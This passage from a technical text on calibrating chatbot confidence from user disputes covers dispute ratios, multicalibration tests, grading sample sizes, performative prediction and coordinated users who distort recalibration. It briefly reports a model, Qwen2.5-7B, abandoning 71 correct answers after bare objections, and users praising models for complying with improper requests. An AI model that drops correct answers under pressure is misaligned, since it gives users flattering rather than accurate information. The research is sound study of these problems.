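Some of this apparent expertise may come from the judge. Luna and the main judge belong to the same family of models, so the label "incorrect" partly reflects that family's own tendencies. When Opus rated the challenges, Luna disputed 25.4% of the correct ones and 49.5% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.9, which is the same as for real users with Opus as the judge. The earlier estimate that calibrating on simulated users would leave a system 8 points underconfident therefore depends on which model judges correctness.

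### Complaints as training data

If complaints reliably marked errors, they would also make good training data. Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints are useful for training. In the conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. However, they counted any sign that the answer had fallen short as negative feedback, including a rephrased request or a demand for more detail. Praise wasn't a reliable sign of quality either, since users tended to praise models for complying with improper requests.

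Researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to two sets of prompts, one where the original answer had drawn a complaint and one chosen at random. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. If complaints pinpointed failures, the complaint set should have helped the models more. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 short conversations, it did for Vicuna-7B but not for Mistral-7B. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, the random set gave better results in all four comparisons, though sometimes only slightly.

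Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the text of the complaint. This improved three of the four results on MT-Bench and worsened all four on WildBench. They suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

The experiment is only indirect evidence, because the benchmarks measure general quality and it did not test whether the original answers were wrong. But its results are consistent with the low ratios for real users in WildChat.

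### A test for information that no rule can supply

A pooled ratio can't show whether users know something that the system could not have inferred. Alur and colleagues test for this more directly. They reason that a physician who can tell which of two patients with identical X-rays is ill must have information that isn't in the X-rays. Identical cases are rare, so they use the pools described earlier, within which no rule's output has a covariance greater than α with the outcome.

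Theorem 4.1 is the earlier result that a regression on a person's judgement J, a number between 0 and 1, beats every rule in the class by a guaranteed margin. The proof takes two steps. A system that reports the pool's average for every case has a squared error of Var(Y). Any rule r in the class has a squared error of

Var(Y) − 2Cov(r, Y) + Var(r) + (E[Y − r])² ≥ Var(Y) − 2α,

so no rule can beat the average by more than 2α. A linear regression on J has a squared error of

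Var(Y) − Cov(J, Y)² / Var(J) ≤ Var(Y) − 4Cov(J, Y)²,

because the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most ¼. Apart from the 2α, then, the judgement beats every rule in the class by at least 4Cov(J, Y)².

For disputes, the exact fraction Cov²/Var is more useful than this guaranteed minimum, because the variance is well below ¼ when disputes are rare. In a pool at 90% confidence where users dispute 19.3% of right answers and 23.8% of wrong ones, the rates observed after challenges, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.193 − 0.238), or about −0.004. Knowing whether the user disputed the answer then lowers the squared error by 0.1%. At the rates based on Opus's ratings, the reduction is about 1%. In the first example of 1,000 answers, where the dispute ratio was 20, it was 24%.

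The test itself is Theorem 4.3, which limits the covariance between C and Y to √(α/2) if some yes-or-no rule r accounts for everything that disputes reveal about correctness. Elementary algebra gives a tighter limit. Since C and Y are then independent once r is known,

Cov(C, Y) = Δ × Cov(r, Y),

where Δ is the difference between the dispute rates of the answers r selects and those it doesn't. Δ can't exceed 1 in size and Cov(r, Y) can't exceed α, so the covariance between disputes and correctness can't exceed α either. With α = 0.001, the limit falls from 0.022 to 0.001. The covariance of −0.004 would pass unnoticed under the published limit, but it breaks the tighter one. The tighter limit also makes the test far more sensitive when disputes are rare.

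### Radiologists against eight algorithms

Disagreement was informative in the X-ray experiment. All eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung for 148 patients (29.6%). The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not, so the algorithms' shared answer was right 72% of the time.

The first radiologist contradicted that answer on 35 X-rays, and the algorithms were right on 17 (49%). The second contradicted it on 49 X-rays, and the algorithms were right on 29 (59%). The third contradicted it on 15, and the algorithms were right on 7 (47%). An adviser who is no more accurate than a model overall can therefore supply useful information when the two disagree.

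The results were similar for two of the four other conditions in the study, and the sample was too small to settle the remaining two. The radiologists gave independent readings and weren't objecting to an algorithm's answer. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of five other radiologists, a standard that may favour readers with the same training.

### Running the test on disputes

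An operator could run the same test on a chatbot's logs:

1. Choose a class of rules based on the input, such as the topic, the wording of the answer and whether it contradicts the user. Multicalibrate the confidence over that class, and treat each confidence level as a pool.
2. Draw a random sample from each pool and have somebody check the answers without seeing how the user replied.
3. Let D be the share of sampled answers that users disputed. Multiply D × (1 − D) by the accuracy of the disputed answers minus the accuracy of the others, which gives the covariance.
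4. Compare the result with α, allowing for sampling error.

With the WildChat rates after challenges, the signal is so weak that the operator would have to check about 3,500 answers from a single pool before the covariance was two standard errors from zero.

The choice of pools matters as much as the sample size, as Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They studied emergency department patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Grouping 2,893 patients by identical values on the nine inputs to a standard risk score produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Using pools that no shallow decision tree could split further reduced the number to seven. Within these pools, physicians' decisions to admit patients still carried information about who would come to harm.

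That information didn't clearly improve the predictions. Using the physicians' decisions lowered the squared error on 724 other patients from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator may likewise find that disputes are informative but that adding them to the confidence score improves it little.

The test also works with free text. A designer can train a model to predict from the user's reply whether the first answer was right, and use its output instead of a yes-or-no record of whether the user disputed the answer. The test would then take into account the difference between "are you sure?" and a detailed correction.

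*ChatBench* (2025) provides data for testing this without asking a model to judge correctness. It contains 7,336 answers and conversations in which paid participants used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B to work on exam questions with known answers. Someone would still have to label the disputes, and the participants may object less than people who care about the answer.

### Ordinary users and experts

Three other studies let us estimate how selectively people reject an AI's answers when the right answer is known. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and people's own first judgements contradicted it, and in another 13% it was wrong and they contradicted it. People were therefore about 2.1 times as likely to disagree with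 a wrong answer as with a right one. After seeing the AI's answer, they adopted it in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. This left them about 2.5 times as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a language model's answer with cited sources. The study's counts imply that their final answers differed from the model's 10% of the time when the model was right and at least 34% of the time when it was wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings and 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted.

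| Who disagreed | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Ratio | Accuracy when disputed, at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 16.0% | 42.9% | 2.7 | 77% |
| Radiologist 2 | 27.4% | 47.6% | 1.7 | 84% |
| Radiologist 3 | 6.6% | 19.0% | 2.9 | 76% |
| People in ten datasets, after advice | 18% | 45% | 2.5 | 78% |
| Physicians, after advice | 10% | at least 34% | at least 3.2 | at most 74% |
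| Experts on teaching videos | 10% | 44% | 4.4 | 67% |

Most of these ratios are higher than those for real users in WildChat. Expertise may be one reason, but many people in the ten datasets were laypeople. Participants also had to judge every case, whereas chatbot users choose when to object. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and knowing the right answers avoids the mislabelling that may have lowered the WildChat ratios.

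Even experts object less when a wrong answer looks well supported. When a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the model. If at least one did, the physician kept it in only 8 of 23. Sources that seemed supportive also made physicians less likely to reject right answers, by a similar proportion. An objection was therefore about as informative with such sources as without them, but with them physicians did not object to most of the wrong answers.

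Ordinary users vary a great deal in how well they notice errors. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those responses contained an error. Users often failed to notice, but one who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it invented something.

Some objections have little to do with the answer. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment that made participants 4.5 points less likely to follow advice they knew was 85% accurate. The answers they substituted were right about 25% of the time, and their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 points. That is the expected drop if the advice they newly rejected was as accurate as the rest, so the extra rejections carried no information about errors.

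Users may not become more selective with experience. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones. But without feedback on who was right, those with an unhelpful assistant ended up trusting it as much as others trusted a helpful one.

These figures are reassuring for services with a general public like WildChat's that rely on ordinary calibration or correct confidence in advance. At 90% confidence, ratios of 1.2 to 1.9 leave an error of 2 to 8 points on disputed answers, far below the 59 points in the first example. Recalibrating only on whether a user disputes an answer would gain little, so a designer who wants to learn from these users would do better to look at what they write.

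The case for recalibrating is stronger in workplaces where experts use the system, such as hospitals. At the *EduPanel* rates, knowing about a dispute would lower the squared error at 90% confidence by about 9%, compared with 0.1% to 1% at the rates for WildChat challenges. A designer who prefers to assume a limit on the dispute ratio could reasonably start with G = 2 or 3 for the public and 5 for experts, then check that limit against a sample.

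For a dispute to make an answer given with 90% confidence more likely wrong than right, the ratio must exceed 9, and none of the estimates comes near that. If the confidence is well calibrated, a bare objection, even from an expert, is therefore not enough reason to abandon such an answer. At 60% confidence the threshold is only 1.5, and an objection from an ordinary user may be enough.

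## How much data the guarantees need and when they stop holding

To set a confidence for disputed answers, or to estimate a dispute ratio, a designer needs answers that somebody has graded as right or wrong. Suppose about 80% of the answers in a cell are right, and the designer wants a 95% confidence interval of 5 percentage points either way. The usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 graded answers.

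Ten confidence levels need about 2,460 graded disputes. If users dispute 10% of answers and each conversation supplies one answer, collecting that many disputes takes about 24,600 conversations. Dividing each level into four topics raises the figures to 9,840 disputes and 98,400 conversations. A large service has that many conversations, so the main difficulty is grading. At ten minutes per answer, grading 2,460 answers takes 410 hours.

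These figures are lenient because, although each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Raising the joint chance to 95% takes about 500 graded answers per cell. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes about 984, four times the original 246.

This affects recalibrating after a dispute the most, because that method needs grades for answers that users disputed. Ordinary calibration can use any graded answers, so 2,460 conversations are enough for ten levels. Correcting confidence in advance can also use any graded answers, and ungraded logs are enough to estimate the dispute propensities.

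Correction in advance takes many more graded answers when the designer wants many groups. Suppose a flagged group contains 10% of all answers and the designer wants its average calibration error to be at most 5 points. The group-weighted ECE, ε, then has to be at most 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. Ignoring constants, the general rate of 1/ε³ requires 8 million graded answers, while the rate of 1/ε² for a small, fixed number of groups requires 40,000. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that the higher rate can apply even to a very simple problem, in which the chance of a good outcome rises steadily with a single input.

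### Sharing data between cells

A designer can reduce these numbers by pooling data across cells, for example by assuming that the dispute ratio R is the same at every confidence level. The accuracy of disputed answers at calibrated confidence p is then p/(p + R(1 − p)), so the designer estimates one number instead of ten.

For example, suppose graders check 246 disputed answers given at 90% confidence and find that 80% are correct. That gives R = 2.25, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 3.1. If we apply the same ratio to disputed answers at 60% confidence, none of which have been graded, we estimate that 40% are correct. But if the true ratio at that level is 1.2, 56% are correct and the estimate is 16 points too low.

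A milder method moves each cell's observed accuracy part of the way towards the average of all cells. If the cells' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best weight for a cell's own data is n/(n + 64), where n is the number of graded answers in the cell and 64 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome, 0.16, divided by 0.05². Using the average in effect adds 64 graded answers to each cell, so each cell needs 182 of its own instead of 246.

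Sharing data across cells reduces the amount needed, but it biases the estimates for unusual cells. For example, if a cell with 64 graded answers has a true accuracy of 65%, its estimate will average 72.5%. Heavy sharing can therefore hide the cells that multicalibration is meant to find. With too little sharing, the estimates for small cells overfit.

### Grading without using the dispute

The grades have to be independent of the user's complaint and of the model's response to it. If an operator counts every complaint in the logs as proof of an error, all disputed answers are wrong by definition. In the example of 1,000 answers, measured accuracy would be 0% for the disputed answers instead of 31%, and 100% for the rest instead of 94%.

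An operator might instead count an answer as wrong if the model withdraws it. In Tran's experiment, this rule would mark as wrong the 71 correct answers that Qwen2.5-7B abandoned after a bare objection. Calibrating a system on these grades would lower its confidence in answers because it tends to withdraw them.

Even human graders can introduce bias if they read the complaint first. Suppose users are 1.2 times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one, so that 88% of disputed answers given with 90% confidence are right. If the complaint persuades graders to mark 5% of those right answers as wrong, measured accuracy falls to 84%. Wrong answers would then appear 1.7 times as likely to be disputed as right ones, with most of that difference coming from the graders' errors.

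A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of error. If graders mislabel a tenth of right answers and a tenth of wrong ones, they would measure a true accuracy of 80% as 74%. The 5-point margin in the first calculation assumes perfect grading.

Operators may prefer to grade only the answers that users dispute. Those grades are enough to fit a confidence after a dispute, but not to check ordinary calibration or calculate the dispute ratio. Alur and colleagues mention the general form of this problem, called the selective labels problem, in which past human decisions leave some outcomes unobserved. A designer can instead grade separate random samples of disputed and undisputed answers and weight each sample by its true share of all answers. Simulated users could supply disputes over questions with known answers, but they don't dispute answers the way real users do.

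Poor grading harms all four options, even the one that assumes a limit on the dispute ratio, because that option still starts from calibrated confidence. On open questions, methods that calibrate the revised answer also need a second grade, for that answer.

### When the displayed confidence changes who disputes

Correcting the model's confidence can change which answers users dispute. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence the data they are meant to predict. Its example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, where the higher rate makes default more likely.

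Unlike a prediction about a loan, the confidence displayed with an answer can't change the outcome being predicted, which is whether the answer was right. It can change whether a user disputes the answer. Ordinary calibration and multicalibration over groups based on the input don't depend on who disputes, so displaying the confidence doesn't affect them as long as users keep asking the same kinds of question.

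The weighted condition for disputes survives too, with a small extension. Let r(x, v) be the chance that a user disputes an answer with input x when the system displays confidence v. The designer requires

| E[ r(X, f(X)) × (Y − f(X)) ] | ≤ α

for every plausible response r in a chosen class. Under ignorability, the earlier bound of α divided by the dispute rate then holds whichever response in the class turns out to be true. This extension isn't a published theorem. The designer doesn't have to deploy the system to check the condition, because the distribution of X and Y stays the same.

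However, ignorability may fail, and the remaining covariance between disputes and correctness can now change with the display. Suppose a system displays 80% for 200 answers, 130 of which are right. Users dispute 20% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. After the designer corrects the display to 65%, users dispute 40% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

| Displayed confidence | Right answers disputed | Wrong answers disputed | Accuracy when disputed |
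|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26 | 35 | 43% |
| 65% | 52 | 49 | 51% |

The new display is correct for the 200 answers as a whole. But if a system had learned from the old conversations how confident to be after a dispute, its confidence would be about 9 points too low. The dispute ratio also falls from 2.5 to 1.75, so a bound based on old data may no longer be accurate. This feedback does the most harm to recalibration after a dispute and to bounds that rely on an estimated ratio.

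No published experiment appears to have measured how displayed confidence affects disputes. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) provides a way to learn this effect. It covers cases where a decision affects a person's outcome but not the person's existing characteristics. Here the decision is what to display, and the outcome is whether the user disputes the answer. The method needs randomly assigned decisions, so an operator might hide the confidence from a random half of users.

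This experiment needs no grading, because the log records the outcome. Suppose an operator wants to estimate the dispute rate under each of 1,000 rules for choosing the display, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% probability. Kim and Perdomo's bound gives a sample size of about 34,000 conversations for two possible displays. For ten displays it gives about 850,000, because the sample size grows with the square of the number of displays.

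They also show that multiaccuracy extends efficiently to this setting, while a direct translation of multicalibration does not. The direct translation needs a cell for every combination of predicted outcomes under all the displays. With ten levels of predicted probability, two displays need 100 cells and ten displays need 10 billion. The weighted condition for disputes controls an average, so multiaccuracy is enough for it.

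Their guarantee can also cover a different mix of people, provided the predictions didn't cause the change. Kim and Perdomo write that if predictions change both the people and their outcomes, it isn't obvious what stays constant for a model to learn. In disputes, a natural candidate for what stays constant is whether a given answer to a given question is right.

### Retraining on new disputes

When a model's answers affect later conversations, developers can collect those conversations and retrain. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model if the loss function is suitably curved and the population responds mildly enough to changes in the model, but it can fail to do so without these conditions.

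Suppose a system adds a source to its answer whenever the predicted chance of a dispute exceeds 50%, and users dispute an answer exactly when it has no source. If the prediction is 100%, the system adds a source and nobody disputes the answer, so retraining lowers the prediction to 0%. The system then omits the source and everyone disputes the answer, so retraining raises the prediction to 100% again, and the cycle repeats forever.

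*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that randomising between models solves this. If a learning algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, a system that picks at random among the models the algorithm has produced is approximately stable, and the approximation improves over time. In the example, the system could alternate between predictions just above and just below 50%. Users would then dispute half of the answers, and no fixed prediction would fit those data better than 50%.

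The theorem holds no matter how users respond, even if predictions change both inputs and outcomes. It therefore covers a system that treats disputes as part of its input, which makes it the closest result to the problem of recalibrating after a dispute. But stability only means that no other single model in the class would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the same data, and it doesn't guarantee calibration within each group.

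*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that the stronger property, multicalibration, is always achievable when predictions change outcomes but not inputs, even if people don't respond smoothly to the predictions. A designer can therefore predict dispute rates that match the actual ones, even though the predictions influence them. For 20 groups, one of the paper's bounds guarantees with 95% probability that the error is below 0.05 after about 81,000 conversations and below 0.01 after about 2 million.

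Perdomo also proves that such predictions may be useless. Suppose the outcome always occurs with whatever probability is predicted. Predicting 50% every time and predicting 100% every time are then both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a squared error of 0.25 and the second has an error of zero. A designer can't choose between them on calibration alone.

### Users who adapt or manipulate the system

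Online multicalibration is designed for situations where users may learn how a system reacts and change their behaviour to exploit it. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) lets an adversary choose each new case and its outcome after seeing everything so far. The system receives the case, makes a prediction and then receives the outcome.

Their method uses a penalty that stays small only if the predictions are calibrated in every group. If the system knew the chance of each outcome in the next round, it could predict that chance and barely increase the penalty. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that some randomised prediction does equally well without that knowledge. After T rounds, the largest error for any one group and confidence level is roughly √(log |G| / T), where |G| is the number of groups.

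Adding up the errors at all confidence levels gives a stricter measure. Suppose a system knew the true chances and rounded them to m levels. Rounding would add a total error of up to about T/m, and chance variation would add about √(mT). The two errors are about equal when m is about the cube root of T, which gives a total error of about T^(2/3) and an average error of about T^(−1/3).

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can improve on this rate in general. The proof uses only three groups: predictions well above the true chance, predictions well below it and predictions close to it. A forecaster can sometimes reduce its ordinary calibration error by making errors in opposite directions cancel, but those errors still show up in the first two groups. Disputes could create similar groups, for instance if users object whenever the displayed confidence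 is well above what they think is justified.

The table converts the average error into the largest possible calibration error within a group that contains 10% of the answers. It ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Graded answers | Average error, T^(−1/3) | Largest error in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 points |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 point |

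The problem is easier when users aren't adversaries. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) describes recent methods that keep the worst-case guarantee but reduce the total error to about √T when cases come independently from a fixed population. At that rate, a million graded answers would reduce the last column to about 1 point.

Calibrating on a small, fixed set of groups based only on the input is again no harder than ordinary calibration. The best rate for ordinary calibration is unknown but lies between T^0.544 and slightly less than T^(2/3). *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zihan Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient method whose error grows more slowly than T^(2/3). *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that correcting an existing predictor to an error of ε without increasing its loss takes about 1/ε³ rounds.

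All these guarantees assume that the system receives the true outcome. If it uses users' verdicts instead, a manipulative user can choose the outcome, and the system becomes calibrated to whatever users claim. Only independently graded answers should therefore count towards T.

Manipulation can do harm even when the grading is perfect. In the example of 1,000 answers, 18 of the 58 disputed answers are right. If a coordinated group also disputes 100 right answers that nobody else disputed, 118 of the 158 disputed answers are right, and a correctly recalibrated system reports 75% confidence after a dispute instead of 31%. The system is calibrated on average, but it responds much less to honest users who have found an error.

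The designer can limit the damage by grouping disputes by the user's record, if the system can see that record when it predicts. Using new accounts would get around this defence. Ordinary calibration and corrections based on the input are safe from the attack as long as their grades and groups don't depend on disputes. An assumed limit on the dispute ratio is vulnerable, because the ratio in this example falls from 20 to about 3 without any change in the model.

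Online guarantees, like conversation calibration, hold only on average over a long sequence of conversations, not for each one. Collina and colleagues obtain a result for a single conversation, but it holds only with high probability and requires two perfect Bayesian reasoners who share a correct prior.
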